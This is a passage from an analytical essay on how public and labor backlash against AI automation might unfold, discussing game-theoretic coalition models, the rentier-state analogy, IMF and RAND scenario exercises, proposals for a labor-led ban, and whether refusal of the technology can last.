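The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. When they surveyed 10,980 American adults, the median answers implied something close to substantial change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected only a small decline by 2030 in the share of people working or looking for work, about as much as population aging would cause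 anyway. If these forecasts are right, most workers will still have labor to withhold at the end of the decade.

### Why early victims fight alone

Automation reaches some occupations years before others. The first people to lose work need help from people who still have leverage, and those people may prefer to wait. Park and Tegmark (2023) built a game-theoretic model of this problem in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*.

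In the model, one side wants to restrict AI to uses that help people do their jobs, and the other wants to replace people freely. Each side consists of one or more parts, which fight a series of battles that the larger part is more likely to win. The first side to run out of parts loses. Dividing a movement makes each part weaker but lets the movement survive more defeats. Park and Tegmark prove that against a strong enough opponent, complete unity gives the best chance of winning.

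For example, suppose the opponents of replacement face a side with twice their total strength, divided into two parts. If the opponents are united, they win each battle half the time and, in the model, have a 33% chance of winning overall. If they split in two, they win a third of the battles and have a 20% chance overall. If they split in three, their overall chance falls to 11%.

The players in the game are the members of the movement, who vote on whether to unite. Uniting costs each member *c* at the start. If the movement wins, each gains *b* in every later year. With a yearly discount rate *d*, a member gains from uniting only if

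(increase in the chance of winning) × *b* ÷ *d* > *c*

A lawyer might be deciding whether to spend $5,000 of her time on illustrators' lawsuits against AI companies. She expects restrictions on AI to protect $10,000 a year of her own income, which is worth $100,000 today at a 10% discount rate. If her support unites two parts of the movement and raises the chance of winning from 20% to 33%, it is worth about $13,000 to her. That is more than the $5,000 of time, so she should help.

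Small changes in her beliefs would stop her. Park and Tegmark describe five:

- She cares mostly about the present. At a discount rate of 50%, the benefit falls to about $2,700.
- She underestimates the threat to her own work. If she expects to lose only $1,000 a year, the benefit is about $1,300.
- She thinks AI will make her better off, so she wants the movement to lose. The electricians in the extreme scenario would be in this position.
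- She thinks AI companies are certain to win, so her help would make no difference.
- She thinks they are certain to lose, so her help is unnecessary.

Park and Tegmark use digital artists to illustrate the problem. In 2022, AI image generators were promising but clumsy, and many artists decided the threat was exaggerated. A year later the pictures were much better, and some artists had lost their income. Artists suing AI companies then had trouble finding lawyers to take their cases.

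The remedies follow from the five beliefs. Early victims have to convince others that the same thing will soon happen to them and that resistance could succeed. A visible victory can help show that it could. Park and Tegmark think the Hollywood writers' contract of 2023 helped the actors win theirs, and they credit the writers with acting early. During the strike, the actor and writer Justine Bateman warned, "This is the last time any of these unions will have leverage." Park and Tegmark also want movements to turn contracts into laws, which would protect workers who have no union.

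The model assumes that any member can veto unity, so nobody can stay out and still benefit from a united campaign. This makes the model too optimistic in one respect, because in practice a lawyer who does nothing still gains if the illustrators win, and she may decide to leave the effort to others. It also makes the model too pessimistic in another, because a real coalition can go ahead without its most reluctant members.

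The historical evidence that divided movements lose is thin. Park and Tegmark cite corporate campaigns and wars in which a divided side lost, but a fair test would also include divided movements that won. Opponents of data centers may be one such movement, since the Republicans and Democrats among them have won local votes while objecting to different things.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from rents, chiefly from oil, rather than from taxing the public. Political scientists call them rentier states. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy observed that such governments could pay for their activities without their citizens' taxes, buy off pressure groups and suppress dissent. Later writers used the phrase "no representation without taxation" to sum this up.

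Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will create the same incentives on a larger scale. Companies and governments that earn their income from AI instead of people would get no return from schools, wages or unemployment benefits, and would stop paying for them. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes a similar argument about taxes on work, which are governments' largest source of revenue. It overstates the comparison by saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are better read as evidence that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable and still give them little say.

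The evidence from oil is weaker than these writers suggest. Smith and Waldner acknowledge in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that most studies find oil harms democracy, but point out that the studies disagree about what the harm is and where it occurs. In the first books on rentier states, scholars described Middle Eastern countries without comparing them with countries that had no oil. Because the Middle Eastern countries had long been autocratic, these scholars didn't claim that oil had caused autocracy.

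Smith and Waldner find that Latin American oil producers became democratic while Middle Eastern ones did not. Mexico and Indonesia ended long dictatorships while producing oil, and the United States and Canada grew rich on natural resources and stayed democratic. The Shah of Iran fell in 1979 despite his oil money. Smith and Waldner conclude that the resource curse, if it exists, is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

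Norway is the most encouraging case. It invests much of its oil money abroad through a public fund, and voters have become unhappy that the government won't spend more of it. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* finds that this discontent has probably reduced trust in politicians, but describes the effect as a mild form of the resource curse. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall, though it was already a democracy when it found oil. Most Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so the case doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' work.

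Even the extreme scenario wouldn't turn the United States into an oil state by 2030. Suppose the government taxes labor income at 25% and capital income at 15%. Labor would provide 71% of that revenue without AI, and 58% if labor's share of income fell to 45%.

Unlike an oil field, AI profits can also move, because a company can report its profits from software in whichever country taxes them least. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares several taxes and finds that, in the long run, corporate tax collects almost nothing from AI, while a levy on AI revenue works well. Irwin and colleagues propose a similar tax on tokens, collected where customers use the models, and want it in place before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

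If AI profits escape taxation, the government will still depend on its workers but will have less and less money to help them. Taxing those profits successfully would let it support people who lose their jobs, but it would then depend on AI for its income, and those people would depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the public's economic security then rests entirely on its political influence. Government support can end quickly, as it did when Congress let an expanded child tax credit lapse at the end of 2021, even though the credit had greatly reduced child poverty.

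### Power that doesn't come from wages

Retired people are strong evidence that political influence doesn't depend on work. Most of them do little that an employer would pay for and could not hold an effective strike. Yet American retirees receive Social Security and Medicare, and politicians are afraid to cut either. Retirees vote, have organizations, and share an interest in defending these programs. People who lost their jobs to AI would also have the right to vote, and they could outnumber retirees.

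Voters might be less willing to support these people than they are to support retirees. Most voters expect to retire one day, and many have retired parents, so workers support pensions partly for their own sake. They also think retirees earned their pensions. A 30-year-old whom no employer has ever needed might get less sympathy. But if AI threatened most occupations, most voters would have reason to think they could lose their jobs next, and Park and Tegmark's remedies depend on that belief.

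Property gives people income and legal rights even if they have no job. Anyone who owns shares would benefit from the 81% increase in capital income in the extreme scenario, but very unevenly, because many people own little beyond a home. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* also describes an economy that still has jobs for people but no longer needs their savings to pay for more automation. Workers there could sell all their shares in AI companies without making it harder for those companies to raise money.

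The elections of November 2026 provide more direct evidence. Opponents of data centers won almost every local contest without withholding any work, and many of them had jobs that gave them no leverage over any AI developer. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these voters still lived in a country that needed their taxes and labor, so the elections can't show what happens when it doesn't. That is true, but it also means people can still use their votes to obtain lasting legal rights while their leverage at work is declining.

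## What a backlash could lead to

People who don't get such rights in time may demand much harsher measures later. This backlash could end in very different ways, depending on what sets it off and who leads it. The table compares six possible outcomes, which can overlap or turn into one another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

| Scenario | Trigger | Path | Result |
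|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting stigma | Job losses or an outrage that people blame on AI | Researchers, investors and suppliers leave the field | Advanced AI arrives years later |
| Steady friction | Everyday resistance, regulation and shortages | Employers adopt AI slowly and unevenly | Weaker growth, fewer sudden job losses |
| Labor-led ban | Rapid automation in many countries at once | Unions and small firms press governments for a treaty | Research on advanced AI stops |
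| Radical movement | Anger that established parties ignore | A party campaigns on banning AI and wins office | Punitive bans, perhaps a weaker democracy |
| Halt after an accident | A large AI malfunction | Governments agree to stop | Nobody develops AGI |
| Restriction on public use | Job losses, then a terrorist attack using AI | A government bars the release of new models | Advanced AI continues in secret |

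### Lasting stigma

A moral stigma could slow AI without any new law. If people came to see building advanced AI as shameful, as many now see selling cigarettes, some talented researchers would choose other careers, some investors would put their money elsewhere, and suppliers would worry about their own reputations. Restrictive laws would also be easier to pass. Unemployed lawyers, accountants and programmers could organize a movement against AI effectively, since they would have education, political contacts and free time.

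Stigma works better against a product that few people want. Scientists and governments could easily condemn human cloning because hardly anyone wanted to clone a baby. Cigarette makers, however, are still profitable after decades of stigma because people keep buying cigarettes. AI has many more customers, including many of its critics, and it is hard to shame an engineer for making something that the critics use themselves.

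Stigma would also drive out the researchers who care most about public opinion, leaving the work to those who care least. And it would have to spread beyond the United States, or it might mainly change which country's researchers develop the technology first. The Chinese public is far more positive about AI than the American public, according to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay whose author has ties to OpenAI and Harvard.

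### Friction that slows adoption

The mildest scenario is barely a backlash. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario exercise that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held in December 2025. Its account extends a discussion by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek for the Peterson Institute, a think tank.

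About 50 IMF staff and outside experts considered two five-year scenarios. In both, AI can do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, and only the speed of adoption across the economy differs. Regulation, public resistance, and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow adoption in the "baseline" scenario, while very little slows it in the "runaway" scenario. Small groups first discussed what would happen if governments kept their current policies, and then what governments could do.

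Participants expected runaway adoption to bring more growth, but also earlier and larger job losses. People without wages would default on loans, which would weaken banks, and governments would collect less tax just as more people needed help. They expected slow adoption to put much less strain on existing tax, monetary and financial systems, but to bring weaker growth, especially in industries that faced tight regulation or strong public resistance.

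Licenses, unions and political influence helped older workers keep their jobs, while younger, less experienced workers were more likely to be displaced, and some people gave up looking for work. Barhoumi and colleagues also warn that hesitant adoption can prolong instability and financial stress. A country might go through years of anxiety about AI with little gain in income.

The exercise recorded informed opinions and did not test them. It also can't show how much good public resistance does, because the baseline future combined resistance with power shortages and a lack of skills. Barhoumi and colleagues favor retraining, help finding jobs, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs. They advise against trying to impede the technology.

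### A ban led by workers

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred hope for a much more drastic result, a long-lasting ban on research into advanced AI, because they think such AI could destroy humanity. Other philosophers had proposed letting AI accidents happen and using the alarm to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a company can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, that a large one may leave nobody able to respond, and that a truly dangerous system might give no warning. They argue that mass unemployment is more likely to come in time for people to act and is much harder to explain away.

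This argument depends on the speed of automation. When automation is gradual, some people find new work, governments calm others with small concessions, and the rest may blame themselves for not learning new skills. When it affects many occupations at once, workers can see that they share a problem they didn't cause. Some may also decide that retraining is pointless because AI will take the next job too.

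Unions would lead the movement. Small businesses and even employers' organizations might join if they expected AI to ruin them. Sterri and Skjelbred think labor movements could coordinate across borders better than the small AI safety community can, and could press governments to sign and enforce a worldwide ban. Most supporters would want to save their jobs, and any reduction in extinction risk would be a by-product.

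Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain". On that view, somebody who wants a ban may, for now, have reason to support faster automation and to oppose anything that softens its effects, such as labor protections or a universal basic income.

They grant that the plan is ethically dubious, but defend it by arguing that people generally accept job losses from automation because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. That defense doesn't fit a plan meant to stop the technology, because the ban would deny the people who lost their jobs much of the long-run gain that was supposed to justify their losses.

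The plan could also increase the dangers it is meant to reduce. Rapid unemployment might increase the number of skilled people willing to use AI for an attack. It might also bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to negotiate, and it could raise the risk of war. Sterri and Skjelbred recognize all of these risks but reply that AI has spread through businesses so slowly that there is still room to speed up adoption before chaos becomes likely.

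Another objection is that the backlash would come too late, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model long before employers adopt it widely. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for better models only if the current ones earn money, so widespread automation should come before dangerous models. That answer was more convincing when companies sold their best models as soon as they had them. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, points out that leading American developers now hold back their most advanced models for fear of misuse. Developers can therefore use income from older models to fund work on models they never release to the public.

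Unions would also be unlikely to trust or follow people who had helped put their members out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred have publicly suggested that some members of the AI safety community could speed up automation while others built alliances with labor, but they admit that the plan might fail if it became known.

The threshing-machine riots support the first step of the argument, since the link between machines and unrest was stronger where laborers had few other jobs nearby. The later steps are more doubtful. Workers who had gained from AI, as electricians might, would have little reason to join a general strike, and by the time unemployment was high enough for one, many workers would have lost their leverage. They would still have votes, so supporters of a labor-led ban would probably have to win elections in several countries rather than rely on a general strike.

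### A radical movement in power

A political party might mobilize public anger about AI before unions do. A ban is easier to campaign on than a change to unemployment insurance, and few voters feel strongly enough about AI to defend it. McGuire cites a poll in which 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. He expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. That is a bold forecast, since almost no voters named AI as their main concern in the spring of 2026.

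So far, the established parties have taken up the issue. Democrats won governorships while promising to pause data centers, and some Republicans made the same promise. Their demands were temporary and concerned particular buildings. An outsider gains less from an issue when both main parties already compete for it. A radical movement is therefore more likely if the new governors' pauses fail to hold down electric bills, or if jobs disappear and neither party responds.

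A movement that won office by attacking AI companies might not want to give up AI. McGuire explains that the government can buy records of people's locations, purchases and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and that AI makes these records cheap to analyze. The "2030" essay adds that AI systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to target its opponents. A new government could therefore win public approval by banning AI from offices and hospitals while still using it for surveillance.

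### When governments have no plan

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, have used games to explore how institutions might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. People from government, business and civil society took part in one of two kinds of scenario in which advanced AI caused severe disruption. One kind was an economic crisis, and the other was about business and civil society.

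In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. They also collected players' views on the capabilities, plans and policies a government would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control collapsed.

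Players in a simulated government know that nobody will lose a job or an election, so these games are better evidence of what officials think they lack than of what an angry public would do. But a lack of policy tools matters a great deal for how a backlash ends, because a government that can't replace people's incomes quickly may resort to measures its leader can order alone. The audit that stopped data center connections in Texas, for example, required only an order from the governor and had no end date.

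In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight scenarios in an earlier RAND set, the whole world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction. This is the cleanest of the six outcomes in the table and perhaps the hardest to reach, because the malfunction would have to frighten rival governments into agreeing without leaving them too damaged or suspicious of one another to enforce the agreement.

### How a backlash can miss its target

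The "2030" essay describes a scenario in which a backlash leads to disaster. People blame AI for large job losses, fairly or not, and their opposition slows data center construction. AI companies run short of computing capacity and reserve what they have for their most profitable customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release. After that, only the developers and the national security agencies use the most advanced systems. China begins its own secret program, each country fears the other's, and eventually one of them is tempted to strike first.

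The full sequence deserves little weight. Even if each of its eight or so steps were 70% likely given the one before, the chance of reaching the end would be about 6%. The essay offers it only as a rough outline of one way things could go wrong. The individual steps are more plausible, and several show how public anger can lead to restrictions on the wrong thing.

Data centers are the easiest target for a backlash because residents can see them and a council can refuse them. The council has no say over a model that a company uses only internally. If refusals make computing scarce, a developer may serve fewer small customers while continuing its internal research, which would reduce the public's access to AI without increasing its control over the technology.

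Refusal can also move work to places where people have less say. In the IMF exercise, participants expected energy rules and cultural attitudes toward AI to affect which countries attracted investment. A data center built in a country without local votes on zoning, instead of in Virginia, does the same work under less scrutiny. An employer that can't get permission to use AI in its own country may send the task to a foreign contractor that uses it.

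A halt on selling AI could store up trouble if research continued. Sterri and Skjelbred use this argument against banning deployment alone. Investors could keep paying for better models while they lobbied to end the ban, and the temptation to lift it would grow with every improvement. McGuire cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months. At that rate, a two-year ban would cover six doublings, and the models released at the end would be

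2⁶ = 64 times

as capable as those on sale at the beginning. Employers would not cut 64 times as many jobs, since capability on a test is a poor measure of economic effect. But they would face two years of improvements in one week, and so would the people responsible for checking whether the models were safe.

Banning research but still allowing sales would avoid this, but it might intensify competition in another way. The "2030" essay suggests that companies would try to take as much of the market as possible before research resumed. Workers would then see more automation during the pause. This could also happen if developers moved computing capacity from research to serving customers.

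A backlash may do the most harm by blocking uses of AI that would help people. The "2030" essay describes a future in which the public keeps AI out of self-driving cars and health care while governments rush it into autonomous weapons. This seems plausible because a hospital needs approval from regulators and the trust of its patients, which gives opponents several chances to stop it from using AI, while a military program may need neither and may be secret. Resistance would then mostly affect the most visible uses, whether or not they help people.

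A few opponents may turn to violence. In 2026, an attacker targeted the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Opponents of data centers have overwhelmingly relied on hearings, lawsuits and votes, and one crime is not evidence of what they want. Such an attack would not stop a company from training or selling a model, but it could easily lead officials to treat peaceful opponents as a security threat. The government sent the army against the threshing-machine rioters of 1830, and courts sentenced many of them to death.

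### Whether refusal can hold

All of these scenarios except friction assume that people could make a refusal last. In its essay *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, argues that they can't. It claims that people discover technologies more than they choose them, and that somebody will take the next step once the necessary knowledge exists. Any society that declines a large economic or military advantage, it argues, will fall behind one that accepts it. Mechanize concludes that full automation is inevitable and that a country can decide only whether to lead or follow.

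Mechanize would profit from the future it calls inevitable, but its argument should still be judged on its merits. Inventors do often arrive at the same idea independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876, so the world would have had telephones without either of them. Competition also kept individual pulp mills from spending heavily on clean production by themselves, and AI developers cite it as their reason for not slowing down alone.

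Mechanize's claim is about technologies that give their users an overwhelming advantage. The usual reply is to list technologies that people have restrained, such as human cloning, genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in Austria. None of these examples is very strong, because cloning had few customers, and Europeans and Austrians had good substitutes for what they refused.

Nuclear weapons fit that description much better. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Many other countries could have built them and decided not to, partly because treaties, alliances and inspections changed what they stood to gain. But the "2030" essay points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also entrenched the countries that already had the bomb. A pause on AI might similarly entrench today's leading developers.

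AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because software is easy to copy and an inspector may struggle to tell safety research from research on making AI more capable. A developer might even disguise training a new model as running an old one. Chips and large data centers are easier to count, so an agreement that limited computing capacity would be more likely to work than one that limited ideas.

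Mechanize's argument is weakest on timing. Different societies can invent the same thing at very different times. People in different parts of the world took up farming independently, but thousands of years apart. Even if full automation is certain eventually, refusing it can still delay it for someone's whole working life. A 50-year-old accountant has every reason to care whether it comes in five years or 20.

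### Early friction or late prohibition

McGuire thinks that the longer Congress puts off serious rules, the more pressure builds and the more likely it is to pass a "hastily designed reaction to a crisis". Such a law could protect Americans too little and still ruin the country's ability to compete. He wants the government to act now by testing advanced models before release, limiting its own use of AI for surveillance, and sharing the gains from AI through support for displaced workers and taxes on AI-driven productivity.

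His argument assumes that legislators write better laws when they are calm. That is often true, but calm legislators also put off difficult laws, and sometimes only a crisis gets them to pass one, though the result may be crude. European rules on genetically modified crops came out of a public furor and have lasted for decades.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake for workers. Suppose AI will eliminate 10 million jobs, and people who lose them can find new ones at a rate of 1.5 million a year. If employers make all the cuts in two years, 5 million people a year lose their jobs, and the number out of work peaks at

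2 × (5 − 1.5) = 7 million

If friction spreads the same cuts over five years, the peak is

5 × (2 − 1.5) = 2.5 million

Now suppose employers start at the faster rate and the government bans further replacement after a year. By then, 3.5 million people are out of work, more than there would ever have been at one time with friction, and the ban does not give them their old jobs back. It protects the other 5 million jobs only while it lasts. If a later government lifts it, employers can cut those jobs immediately, with better software than before.

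On these invented figures, friction is gentler and prohibition saves more jobs. The comparison leaves out what everyone else loses when useful technology arrives late. It also depends on a ban working. When the United States banned alcohol in 1920, many of the millions who already drank kept drinking, and the ban was repealed 13 years later. A ban on AI at work would be similarly hard to enforce if employees had grown used to AI over years and could run a model on their own computers.

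In 1974, a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. After a conference the next year at Asilomar, California, most of the work resumed under safety rules, which officials relaxed as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared. The pause came early, when few scientists were involved and no industry yet depended on the results. AI development is long past that stage, but some uses of AI, such as humanoid robots in factories, are still in it.

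Friction and prohibition also work against each other. Sterri and Skjelbred are probably right that slow job losses make a mass movement less likely, so each concession that makes automation bearable weakens the case for stopping it. This is an advantage to people who mainly fear sudden hardship, but it is the very danger that worries people who fear gradual disempowerment, because the public could accept every small step and never reach a point where they all object together.

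Legislators could reduce this conflict by deciding in advance how to respond if automation speeds up. A law could trigger extra income support and a temporary limit on replacing workers if unemployment rises by a set amount, perhaps the two percentage points that Hall expects to start a backlash. If the measures depended on total unemployment, officials wouldn't have to prove which jobs were lost to AI. An ordinary recession would sometimes trigger them too, and a limit on automation would do little good then, so the income support should probably start automatically and the limit should require a vote.
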